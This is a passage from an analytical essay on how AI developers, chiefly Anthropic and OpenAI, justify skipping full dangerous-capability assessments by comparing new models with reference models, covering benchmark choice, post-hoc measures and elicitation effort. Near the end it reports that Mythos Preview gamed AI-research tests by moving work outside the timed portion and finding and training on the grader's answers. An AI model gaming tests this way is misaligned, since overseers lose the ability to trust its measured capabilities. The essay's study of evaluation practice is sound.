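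If a reference model loses its status, the Code's six-month deadline could be hard to meet. Suppose ten models rely on the same reference, and each needs the 20 business days that the Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Testing them one after another would take 200 business days, but six months contain only about 130. A sensible developer would fully assess the most capable of the ten first. If its risk is acceptable, it can become the new reference for the other nine. If not, the others may need urgent attention too.

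It is less clear whether a model accepted by comparison can itself become a reference. Appendix 2.1 requires a reference model to have completed the full process, and the developer of a model accepted by comparison may have skipped or shortened parts of it. On the natural reading, a model with parts still to complete cannot be a reference.

A developer could argue the other side. The full process is to identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they are not. A model accepted by comparison goes through all four steps in lighter form, and the rule requiring outside evaluation exempts such models, so the developer has arguably done everything the Code requires. The natural reading is still better, because signatories are meant to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing risk. But the question is important, and the drafters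 could have settled it in one sentence.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule lets a new model score up to 2 points more than the model it is compared with. If a developer always compares a release with its immediate predecessor, the permitted score after n releases is

S(n) ≤ S(0) + 2n.

If each release is compared only with the one before it and scores 2 points higher, the tenth may score 20 points more than the last fully tested model, even though every comparison was correct. If the tested model scored 60 and the real danger began at 75, the eighth release could reach 76 without a full assessment. At Anthropic's recent rate of one release every 22 days, eight releases would take less than six months.

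Confidence also falls when each model is compared only with the one before it. With the earlier figures of 90% confidence in the original verdict and 95% in each comparison, confidence after ten independent links is only about 54% (0.90 × 0.95¹⁰). If all ten models are compared directly with the tested one, confidence in each remains about 86% (0.90 × 0.95).

A developer should always compare a new model with the last fully tested one. Suppose that model scored 60, a new model can skip the full assessment if it scores at most 2 points higher, and each release gains 2 points. The first release, at 62, can skip it, but the second, at 64, cannot. If the developer fully tests the second release and accepts its risk, it becomes the new reference. Scores can keep rising, but a model that skips the full assessment never scores more than 2 points above one that had it. Faster progress requires more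 frequent full assessments. At 2 points per release the developer must fully test every second model, and at half a point only every fifth.

A fixed reference helps only if the full assessment makes an absolute judgement. The judgement in Anthropic's scenario trial with Mythos Preview was not fully absolute, because a plan would have counted as notable only if graders found it credible, much improved by the model, and distinguishable from the results of earlier models. The last requirement allows drift again. If each generation is slightly better than the one before, graders may never see a clear difference, even after the total improvement has become large.

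Anthropic's policy also leaves the reference point partly open. Under the April version, Anthropic compared a new model only with those in the previous Risk Report. Since 26 May it has also counted models analysed in system cards, a change listed in its changelog as a refinement. But an analysis in a system card can be short and can itself rely on a comparison, as the one on AI research for Opus 4.8 did.

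The Opus 4.8 card did no harm, because that model was weaker than Mythos Preview and the policy uses the strongest model analysed as its baseline. A problem would arise if a new model were slightly stronger than all the others and Anthropic analysed it mainly by comparison, because that thin analysis would become the standard for the next release. Allowing comparison only with models that had been through expert red-teaming and uplift trials would prevent this. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic did more than the policy's wording requires, justifying the comparison partly by the fact that Mythos Preview had been through such tests.

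### The record of medical devices

American medical devices provide the longest record of such chains. Nearly all of them reach the market through the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A device cleared this way can then serve as the predicate for a later one.

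Two studies published in January 2023 examined what happens when the predicate turns out to be faulty. Alexander Everhart of Harvard and colleagues looked at 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, according to FDAnews' *Reforms Needed in FDA's 510(k) Process, Studies Say*. About 11% later had a recall in one of the two more serious classes. Devices whose predicates had ongoing recalls were 14% more likely to be recalled, which is only about one and a half percentage points on a base of 11%. MedTech Dive reports that new devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled.

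The other study, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), led by Kushal Kadakia, also of Harvard, focused on Class I recalls, the FDA's most serious kind. It began with 156 devices that had such recalls between 2017 and 2021, and 56 of them had predicates that had also had a Class I recall. Becker's Hospital Review's *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals* gives the share as 44.1%, which implies a base of about 127 devices, not 156. Devices with recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4) compared with matched devices without recalled predicates.

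Neither study proves that citing a bad predicate causes the later fault. Some kinds of device are hard to make safely, so a new device of that kind will tend to have both a recalled predicate and a recall of its own. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it. The question of cause matters less for the comparison argument, because the predicate's record was a warning whether the predicate caused the later fault or only shared it. FDA rules allowed manufacturers to cite the device anyway. The European Code is stricter, because a reference model must be free of reasonable grounds for doubt and can lose its status.

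There is a serious case for the 510(k) route. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* acknowledges that it has brought many potentially lifesaving devices to market, and most of the devices in Everhart's study had no serious recall. McCarty (2023), in *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalls*, presents the research as another attack on the programme and stresses that the study's main finding concerns predicates with at least three recalls.

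Fuller review does not guarantee safety either. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious recalls. This shows that many faults appear only in use, but not that the two routes are equally good, because those devices are inherently more dangerous. Everhart's team also found fewer recalls among new devices with older predicates, perhaps because faults in those predicates had more time on the market to surface. That finding gives some support to the European exemption for older models.

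The parallel with AI is imperfect, and most of the differences make the AI case harder. The FDA decides whether a device is equivalent before it goes on sale, whereas under the European Code the developer decides for itself. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of intended uses, while a hip implant has only one. Device faults also show up as countable injuries and malfunctions, but a model's help with a biological weapon might not be visible until an attack. A year on the market without known incidents is therefore weak evidence that the reference model was safe.

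AI developers also have some advantages over device makers. They can run the same automated tests on both models in an afternoon, and they can withdraw a model from their own servers far more quickly than a hospital can remove an implant. But Everhart's and Kadakia's teams could do their research only because they knew which predicate each device had cited. Under the Code, a developer justifies its choice of reference model to the AI Office and need not publish even a summary, so outside researchers could not do a similar study of AI models.

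## Which benchmarks are compared

A developer that compares every release with a sound, fully tested reference model can still be wrong about the second premise, that the new model scores no higher on tests that track the dangerous ability. The result can depend on which tests the developer chooses and which number it takes from each. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview shows how, because the company published both models' scores side by side and tried to explain the ones that did not fit.

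### Opus 4.8 beside Mythos Preview

Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026, seven weeks after Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not exceed the older model's abilities in biology or chemistry, so it ran only automated tests for weapons risk. It skipped all tests that need human participants, such as expert red-teaming and uplift trials, and did no dedicated chemical red-teaming. Chemists had found that Mythos Preview was good at pulling together published work but prone to mistakes that would make a plan fail, and Anthropic treated their findings as an upper limit for Opus 4.8. The weapons comparison therefore relied mostly on automated scores.

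Three of the five automated tests concern known weapons: a pair of long virology tasks, a set of virology questions with images, and the DNA screening test. The other two concern new weapons and come from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies. In Dyno's RNA test, a model gets a small set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of others, and designs new sequences to score as high as possible. In its capsid test, a model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will still assemble. Dyno has not published the data for either test, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

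| Automated biology test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1, whole task | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Virology task 2, whole task | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| DNA screening test, successes out of 10 | 7 | 0 |
| RNA test, best design | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| RNA test, prediction over all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| RNA test, median design (new measure) | 6.84 | 8.98 |
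| RNA test, prediction over the top sequences (new measure) | −0.029 | 0.214 |
| Capsid test, reasoning alone | 0.798 | 0.837 |
| Capsid test, four conditions with extra tools or data | 0.746 to 0.831 | 0.827 to 0.844 |

Anthropic's table of scores has 21 rows. Opus 4.8 scores lower in 16 of them, the same in three and higher in two. But the rows come from only five tests. Five of the rows are the same capsid test under different conditions, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

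Anthropic also compared the models on nine general life-science tests. Here Opus 4.8 won one, tied one and lost seven.

| Life-science test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Running standard data-analysis workflows | 87.7% | 88.1% |
| Data puzzles that human experts solved | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| Data puzzles that human experts did not solve | 40.0% | 29.6% |
| Gene activity mapped across tissue | 53.3% | 53.8% |
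| Gene activity in single cells | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Structure and function of molecules | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | 39.6% | 43.1% |
| Organic chemistry | 86.2% | 86.5% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 59.6% | 69.6% |

Three of the seven losses are by half a point or less. The nine tests also don't include a tenth, LABBench2, which measures how well a model answers research questions using sources on the web. Opus 4.8 scored 68.8% on LABBench2's patent questions, compared with 64.3% for Mythos Preview, and trailed by a point on its clinical-trial questions.

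The largest gap in the table is on the one test where Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview. The test consists of puzzles in which a model must work something out from raw data, such as which gene someone has switched off. On the puzzles that independent experts had failed to solve, Opus 4.8 scored 40.0% and Mythos Preview 29.6%. This lead deserves some comment because CB-2 is about standing in for scarce experts, but Anthropic explained only the two weapons tests that went against its conclusion. It could fairly answer that the puzzles have definite solutions that a model reaches by analysing data, while its doubts about Mythos Preview concerned open-ended judgement.

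The relevance of such a result depends on the threshold, which Anthropic had just reworded. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the new wording is strictly harder to meet because it makes the lack of a world-leading specialist the only barrier that matters. He presumes that a well-funded state would have a chance with a group of second-tier virologists. If he is right, the ordinary research skills on which the two models are nearly equal matter more than Anthropic's analysis implies.

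### Two results that went the wrong way

On the DNA screening test, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributed the zero mainly to the faulty grading script mentioned earlier. The detailed scores make this believable. Three of the test's five criteria concern whether the fragments would assemble properly. Mythos Preview was well ahead on two of them (0.842 to 0.30, and 0.931 to 0.772) and far behind on the third (0.088 to 0.457). A script that penalized one particular choice would produce this pattern. Later results also fit this explanation, because they don't follow general ability. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, a stronger model, succeeded for only two pathogens, and in July that Opus 5 succeeded for seven.

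But Anthropic had reported the low score at face value in April, as a test on which Mythos Preview was weaker than the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The fault came up only in May, when the score was an obstacle to the comparison. Developers have more reason to look for errors in a result when it makes a new model look dangerous by comparison than when it makes the earlier model look safe. The best check would have been to correct the script and regrade both models' answers. Anthropic chose to work on better tests for new weapons instead, so its explanation is still an opinion about what the corrected score would be.

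On the RNA test, Opus 4.8 predicted the scores of unseen sequences better than any earlier model. Its rank correlation was 0.786, compared with 0.768 for Mythos Preview, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. In response, Anthropic introduced a new measure, the same correlation over only the top 5% of sequences. On that measure, Mythos Preview scored 0.214 and Opus 4.8 scored −0.029, which is about the same as chance.

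Anthropic's reasoning is sensible, because a laboratory can make only a few candidates and would choose them from the top of the list. A model that reliably separates bad sequences from mediocre ones but cannot pick the best among the good ones is not much help. Other measures also support the ranking, since Mythos Preview's best and median designs both scored higher. It led on three of the four measures.

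The new measure is noisier because it uses about a twentieth of the data. Anthropic describes it once as covering the top 5% of sequences and once as covering those with the highest *predicted* scores. If the second description is accurate, each model is scored on a different set of sequences, and a model that correctly finds the very best ones has the harder task of ranking sequences of nearly equal quality. The new measures also have no human scores for comparison. On the original prediction measure, Opus 4.8 beat the 90th percentile of Dyno's 57 human participants, and Anthropic accepted that it may match top performers at prediction.

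Even if both explanations are right, it matters that Anthropic reached them after seeing the scores. Suppose that two models are equally able and that a developer can choose among four measures once the results are in. If the measures were independent, the chance that at least one of them would put the new model behind is

1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 94%.

Measures from the same test are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but it is still above the 50% that a single measure fixed beforehand would give. This can happen even with an honest developer, if it finds the argument for the reassuring measure a little more persuasive.

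Anthropic kept the new RNA measures in its later system cards, which counts in its favour, since it might have dropped a measure chosen to make one release look good. In June it reported that Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview on the top-sequence measure, so by then the measure was adding to the company's concern. In May, however, Anthropic had no new results to test the measure on, and it cleared the same model whose score had prompted the change.

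### Every test or an average

If a new model is better at some things and worse at others, whether it is more capable overall depends on how the results are combined. Under the strictest rule, the new model must not score higher than the tested one on any relevant test. The European Code's condition is roughly this, and Opus 4.8 would have had trouble meeting it. The screening result alone would have failed it unless the developer could argue that a test with a faulty script was not a state-of-the-art benchmark.

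The strict rule, that the new model must score lower on every test, is safe but rejects many harmless models. Suppose a new model is weaker than the tested one and has a 90% chance of scoring lower on any one test. It would score lower on all of nine independent tests only 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and on all of 21 only 11% of the time. A developer that tests thoroughly is therefore less likely to pass than one that runs only three benchmarks. A rule of this kind also has to specify which tests to run, or it rewards developers for running fewer.

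An average avoids this problem, but the result depends on which tests it includes. Across the nine life-science tests, Opus 4.8 averages 64.9% and Mythos Preview 65.9%. Without the test on laboratory protocols, Opus 4.8 leads 65.6% to 65.4%. If the unsolved data puzzles are left out instead, Mythos Preview leads by more than two points. No one has a neutral way to weigh a protocol error against a data puzzle, so a developer that relies on an average has to defend its weights. The best defence would be to explain which skills an attacker would lack and the model would supply.

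The size of the gap between two models, like its direction, can depend on the benchmark. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview two cybersecurity tests. In CyberGym, a model reproduces known flaws in open-source software from a short description, and Opus 4.8 scored 78.8% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. In the other test, a model tries to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. A developer that ran only CyberGym would have thought the models close and missed the eightfold difference on the Firefox test. Both tests are relevant, and the Firefox test is closer to what an attacker needs.

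The items in a test also affect the comparison. Anthropic found that nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes on the Firefox test relied on the same two bugs, so the test mainly measured whether a model could exploit those two. When Anthropic removed them, the older Sonnet 4.6 did better. Anthropic guesses that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two bugs as promising and wasted its effort on them, and that without them it looked further and found bugs it could exploit.

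### Tests at their ceiling

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both scored a perfect 1.00 on three rows of Anthropic's table: one part of a virology task and two of the screening criteria. Two models that both reach a test's maximum score may be equally capable or very different. If the rule is that the new model must score no higher than the tested one, it will always pass when the tested model has the maximum score, so the result carries no information even though it appears to favour the developer.

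Developers retire tests as models outgrow them. Mythos Preview solved each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, in all ten attempts, and Anthropic dropped the benchmark from the Opus 4.8 assessment. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already left out the weapons tests on which the older Opus 4.5 had reached the top. Dropping such tests is right, because many tied scores would make the comparison look better supported than it is. It also leaves fewer tests, so each remaining one counts for more.

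A sensible rule is to count only tests on which the reference model scored clearly below the maximum, so that the comparison can detect an improvement. The virology questions with images still meet this standard, even though every recent Claude model scores more than twice the human expert average on them.

### The combined index

Anthropic carried over its verdict on automated AI research because Opus 4.8 ranked below Mythos Preview on the company's capability index, the Anthropic ECI. The index adapts a public one from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and fits a statistical model called item response theory to a large table of scores. In its usual form, the expected score of a model with ability θ on a benchmark of difficulty d is

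score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))),

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the curve to all the scores at once gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, so two models do not have to take exactly the same tests. Anthropic fixes the scale by setting one older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, at 130.

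This method is better than a plain average because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is. It draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 benchmarks instead of the 25 it had used for previous launches. On those 11, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, about a third of the way from its predecessor, Opus 4.7 (154.1), to the reference model, Mythos Preview (158.3).

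The index is based on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability. But a model might have an ability of 165 in biology and 150 in everything else. If few of the benchmarks are about biology, its index will be near 150, and a comparison with a reference model at 158 will raise no concern. A general index can support a claim about general ability, which is part of what matters for automating research, but it is weak evidence about any particular danger.

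Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty in the method, and accepts that another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. It estimates the uncertainty by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This measures how much the result depends on the benchmarks Anthropic has, but not how it would change with benchmarks Anthropic doesn't have. Most of the benchmarks are also too easy for Mythos Preview, so the index is least precise for the strongest models, which developers use as references.

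The index can also rank a model higher than a developer's other evidence does. Anthropic gave Opus 5 a score of 162.1, "nominally the highest we have measured", against 161.3 for Mythos 5. The difference is well within the error bars, and the scores rested on different numbers of benchmarks, 40 for Opus 5 and 67 for Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic judged Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 for biological weapons. Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *Claude Opus 5*. He notes that Anthropic pitches Opus 5 as at least as good as Fable 5 on many practical tasks, but he considers it weaker on cyberattack and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. Here the index overstated dangerous abilities, which is the safer kind of mistake, but it would understate them for a model with unusually strong biology.

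### How well cheap tests predict expensive ones

Anthropic explained in July that it may leave out uplift trials and similar work for a model that does not advance the frontier, because they are unlikely to change the risk assessment. That is reasonable if automated tests predict what the omitted work would find, but they may not, because the two measure different things. Mythos Preview fell short of CB-2 because its open-ended reasoning and strategic judgement were poor and it could not reliably separate good ideas from bad ones. An automated test sets a defined task and scores the answer. Anthropic describes its RNA and capsid tests as measuring abilities that are "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences. If two models both have those abilities, their scores reveal little about the judgement that held Mythos Preview back.

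Mythos 5, released in June, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on the virology tests. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on the two long tasks, down from 0.81 and 0.94, and 0.56 on the image questions, down from 0.57. A developer looking only at these tests would have concluded that the new model was no more capable.

The people who tested Mythos 5 by hand disagreed. Anthropic's expert red-teamers called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and a separate Deloitte panel judged it better overall than Mythos Preview. In an exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease, two of three teams of generalist biologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Expert graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI tools. Anthropic had found Mythos Preview clearly short of the CB-2 threshold but concluded that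 Mythos 5 was near it.

Anthropic traced part of Mythos 5's lower virology score to style. The model wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn marks. This explanation also came after the fact, but it raises the estimate of the model's ability, so accepting it is the cautious choice.

Some of the automated tests detected the change. Mythos 5 had the highest median score in every condition of the capsid test, and Anthropic listed that result among its strongest evidence that the model might be near CB-2. It also scored above Mythos Preview on the combined index. A comparison using a broad set of automated tests would therefore have shown that Mythos 5 needed a full assessment, but one limited to tests on known weapons would not have.

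The opposite disagreement arose a month later with Opus 5. It matched or beat Mythos 5 on most of the automated biology tests, including the image questions (0.59 to 0.56) and every condition of the capsid test, so the comparison failed on the second premise as written. Anthropic nonetheless ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5 and ran no human tests. It relied largely on a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project alone. The model had to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein.

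Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, at different effort settings. One run abandoned part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. The other delivered nothing and went silent for its last eight hours. Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

This experiment is closer than any of the benchmarks to the judgement that CB-2 is about, and Anthropic had already written in June that scores on well-defined tasks tend to overstate real-world performance. But it compares only one run of one model with two runs of another. Both models' results can vary widely between attempts at the same task, and a model that gets stuck in loops may avoid them if given a different instruction. The experiment is good evidence for doubting the benchmarks but weak support for skipping the human tests, especially when the benchmarks pointed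 the other way.

The results of uplift trials are mixed. Anthropic found in April that Opus 4.6 was notably better than Opus 4.5 on the RNA test, but biologists in the virus-protocol trial made more fatal mistakes with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5. The groups were too small for this to mean much. Mythos Preview did best on both.

The same trial suggests a cheaper alternative to testing with participants. Anthropic gave the task to Mythos Preview alone, working as an agent with extra tools. Its five runs averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes, close to the 4.3 averaged by the biologists who had used the model, and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of that group. If that holds for other models, a developer could use the same task and marking scheme without participants and get closer to the trial's result than any multiple-choice benchmark does.

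All of this evidence comes from one company, which built or commissioned the tests, ran them and judged the results. The human tests also changed between models, since Anthropic did not report a crop-disease exercise for Mythos Preview. A better study would run the same automated tests and the same uplift trial on eight or ten models and check whether the models rank in the same order on both. That would be expensive, but a developer that plans to skip uplift trials for years would save many times that amount.

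### Fixing the tests in advance

Most of the trouble with Opus 4.8 came from decisions that Anthropic could have made before it had any scores. A developer could write down, for each danger:

- the reference model, the tests, and one main measure for each test;
- how to combine the results, including any weights, and how large a gain to ignore;
- which human tests go ahead if the new model fails the comparison;
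- how to deal with a broken test, such as correcting it, rerunning it on both models and publishing the old and new scores.

Under April's version of the RNA test, Opus 4.8 would have scored lower on design but higher on prediction. If the rule had required lower or equal scores on both, Anthropic would have had to show that the prediction scores, 0.786 and 0.768, were too close to tell apart, or ask a few specialists to look at the ability in question. For the screening test, it would have had to fix the script. These steps would take little work compared with a full set of uplift trials. Anthropic would probably have reached the same verdict, with better reason to believe it.

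Developers could usefully add a rule that late evidence can add tests but never remove them. Under this rule, the protein-design experiment would have been a reason to investigate Mythos 5 further if it had gone badly for that model, but it could not have excused Opus 5 from human testing. The rule could waste experts' time on models that really are weaker. A developer can address this by including the experiment in the standard set, running it several times on every model, and stating beforehand that a poor performance will count as evidence.

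A fixed list of benchmarks goes out of date quickly as models improve and more of its tests become too easy to distinguish between them. By the time Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, the models just before it had already outgrown most of the company's AI-research tests. The developer should revise the list between releases and run the reference model on any new tests. Publishing the list also lets the developer's own training teams see which skills to avoid training. A model with little training on those skills may score low on them but still be capable in related skills that aren't listed. Keeping some tests secret from the people who train the model would help. The developer could also lodge the plan with a regulator or outside evaluator, since outsiders otherwise cannot tell whether it was written before the developer saw the scores.

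No plan can foresee every way a test might break. While taking Anthropic's AI-research tests, Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen on those tests before. It moved work outside the timed part of the program, and it found the grader's answers and trained on them. Anthropic threw out the affected runs, and following the original rules exactly would have produced a worse comparison. In June, Anthropic also found that tool-calling errors had affected some of Opus 4.8's scores in May. The corrected scores were only slightly different, but nobody had known about the errors when the company compared the two models.

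## How hard each model was pushed to perform

A benchmark score depends both on what a model can do and on how hard its testers worked to bring that out, so even a well-chosen, fixed list of benchmarks does not settle a comparison. The third premise of the comparison argument first assumes that the testers drew out both models' abilities equally well. If they gave the older model a better set-up, the new one can look weaker than it is, and they may skip tests it needed.

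### How effort turns into points

Testers can raise a score without making the model more capable. They can write a clearer prompt, give the model tools such as a code interpreter or web browser, or improve the scaffold, the software that passes the model its task, runs its commands and condenses its notes when they grow too long. They can also allow more test-time compute, through longer reasoning, more steps or repeated attempts, or train the model further, usually to stop it refusing dangerous requests. An attacker can do most of these things too, so the score that matters for safety is the one a determined attacker could reach.

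Let S(m, e) be the score of model m when testers spend effort e on it. If they tested the reference model with effort e₀ and the new model with effort e₁, the gap between the published scores has two parts:

S(new, e₁) − S(ref, e₀) = [S(new, e₁) − S(ref, e₁)] + [S(ref, e₁) − S(ref, e₀)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models at equal effort, which is the quantity required for the comparison argument. The second is the effect that the change in effort alone would have had on the reference model.

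Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, show how large the second part can be. The Institute ran expert-level hacking tasks on GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, and OpenAI published the scores. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of the tasks on a single attempt and 90.5% within five attempts, while the older GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% and 71.4%. GPT-5.5 is ahead when both models get the same number of attempts, by 14.3 points on a single attempt. But a tester who compared GPT-5.5's single attempts with GPT-5.4's five would find the newer model 4.7 points behind, because the extra attempts raise GPT-5.4's score by 19 points. The margins of error on these scores run from 13 to 20 points, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain, but the gain from five attempts is about as large for both models.

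### What extra effort has been worth

OpenAI's reports contain several other cases in which testers gave a single model two levels of effort.

| What changed | Model and test | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempt, then best of ten | GPT-5.4 Thinking, simulated sabotage tasks | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| No help, then a rough plan of attack | GPT-5 Thinking, simulated network attacks | 0 of 5 solved | 2 of 5 solved |
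| 16 attempts, then 30 | ChatGPT agent, one simulated network attack | 0 successes | 1 success |

Most of these gains are much bigger than the differences developers have used to rank models. On the nine life-science tests, for example, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 were usually within four points of each other.

The last row shows how easily a short test can miss a rare success. If ChatGPT agent's true success rate is one in 30, 16 attempts would all fail 58% of the time ((29/30)¹⁶). A developer that gave its reference model 30 attempts and the new model 16 could see the reference model succeed and the new one fail every time, even if the two were equally capable.

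Models score higher with more tokens as well as with more attempts. Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write, and they are the usual measure of test-time compute. The Institute allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its shorter tasks and up to 100 million on its simulated networks, and scores were still rising at both limits. Even a very large budget therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Two models can still be compared if their ranking stays the same as the budget grows. But if one gains little from extra tokens while the other keeps improving, their ranking at 10 million tokens could be reversed at 100 million.

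A model's own tendencies affect how long it keeps trying. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the small GPT-5 Thinking Mini did noticeably better than the full GPT-5 Thinking on simulated network attacks. It solved one scenario twice in 30 unaided attempts, while the full model solved none. Given a rough plan, the small model also became the first to solve a harder scenario about an online shop. OpenAI thought this was probably because the full model usually stopped sooner. The small model is unlikely to be the better hacker in general, so the gap looks like a difference in persistence that a better scaffold might remove. A developer using the full model as a reference would have compared new models with an artificially low score.

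The scaffold can lower a model's score even more if the testers don't know how the model was trained to use tools. METR had this problem with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, according to findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. After METR adapted its scaffold to the model, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours per task, significantly better than in METR's first efforts. Even so, METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Identical software may therefore not bring out two models' abilities equally well, because it may suit one of them better.

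Outside testers also change their methods between releases. The security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, gave GPT-5 Thinking 50 turns per challenge in August 2025. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it allowed up to 1,000 turns and condensed the model's notes every 100,000 tokens. The average success rate rose from 35% to 73% on finding and exploiting software flaws and from 49% to 88% on network attacks, but fell from 51% to 48% on avoiding detection. Part of the improvement surely comes from a better model, but the firm also raised the turn limit and used a different selection of challenges, so the published figures don't show how much of the change is due to the model.

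### Refusals and the version under test

A "helpful-only" version of a model, which has been trained not to refuse requests, does not always score higher than the ordinary version. SecureBio tested both versions of GPT-5 Thinking and of OpenAI's earlier model o3, running each benchmark ten times. On a set of questions about human pathogens, the ordinary o3 scored 58.3% and the helpful-only o3 scored 46.0%. The training that removed refusals may have harmed other skills, or the two versions may come from different stages of development.

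The choice of form can also change which model scores higher. On SecureBio's molecular biology questions, the ordinary o3 scored slightly higher than the ordinary GPT-5 Thinking, 49.2% to 48.0%, but the helpful-only GPT-5 Thinking beat the helpful-only o3, 48.2% to 41.1%. On a separate set of very difficult biology questions, GPT-5 Thinking led o3 by 3.5 points in the ordinary forms and trailed it by 0.7 in the helpful-only forms. A developer that compared an ordinary reference model with a helpful-only new model could therefore get a misleading result.

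Another approach is to test the ordinary version and count its refusals separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for its September flagship on each of several biology tests. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, Astra scored 63.3% when OpenAI counted refusals as failures and 90.0% when it counted them as correct answers. The true figure lies between the two. OpenAI warned that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so comparing only the lower scores might have made a stronger model look much weaker than its predecessors. For several tests of expert-level biological design, OpenAI ran both the ordinary and the helpful-only version and reported the better result. This is a sensible rule for any comparison as long as it applies to both models.

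### Choosing a unit of effort

Comparing two models at equal effort requires choosing a measure of effort, and different measures give different results. Developers label reasoning settings "high" or "maximum", but the labels don't fix the amount of computation. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra used fewer reasoning tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at every matching setting. Setting the same token limit for both models favours the one that does more with each token. On a test of taking apart compiled programs, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, even though Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens.

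For misuse risks, money is probably the best unit of effort, since that is what an attacker spends. Irregular found that each success on its long hacking scenarios cost 2.7 times less with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. Two models could have the same success rate with an unlimited budget but differ greatly in what a criminal with $1,000 could do with them. The best comparison would plot each model's score against cost, up to the most a realistic attacker could afford, and require the new model's curve to stay below the reference model's throughout.

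### The "Pro" modes

OpenAI sells several of its models in a second form, called Pro, which uses more computation per answer by running the same underlying model on the problem several times in parallel. Because the model is the same, asking whether a safety verdict on the standard form also covers Pro is a simple way to isolate the effect of effort.

When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it published no separate safety report and referred readers to o3's report because, OpenAI said, the underlying model was the same. However, the two performed differently. Reviewers preferred o3-pro to o3 in every category OpenAI tested, especially science and programming (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

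Two months later OpenAI was more careful with GPT-5. It called the standard model's safety results "strong proxies" for the Pro mode, and did not rerun its tests of refusals, jailbreaks and similar behaviour. It did rerun the biology tests. It said this was because parallel computation can raise scores on some evaluations, and because GPT-5 was close to OpenAI's High threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

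By the same reasoning, OpenAI should have retested o3-pro. OpenAI had put o3 below the High threshold in all three areas it tracks. In August, SecureBio found GPT-5 broadly similar to o3 in biological ability, and OpenAI considered GPT-5 on the cusp of High. If both were right, o3 was probably not far below that threshold in June, and o3-pro, which improved on o3 in every category, could have been closer. This is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High partly to prepare for later models, not because it had firm evidence.

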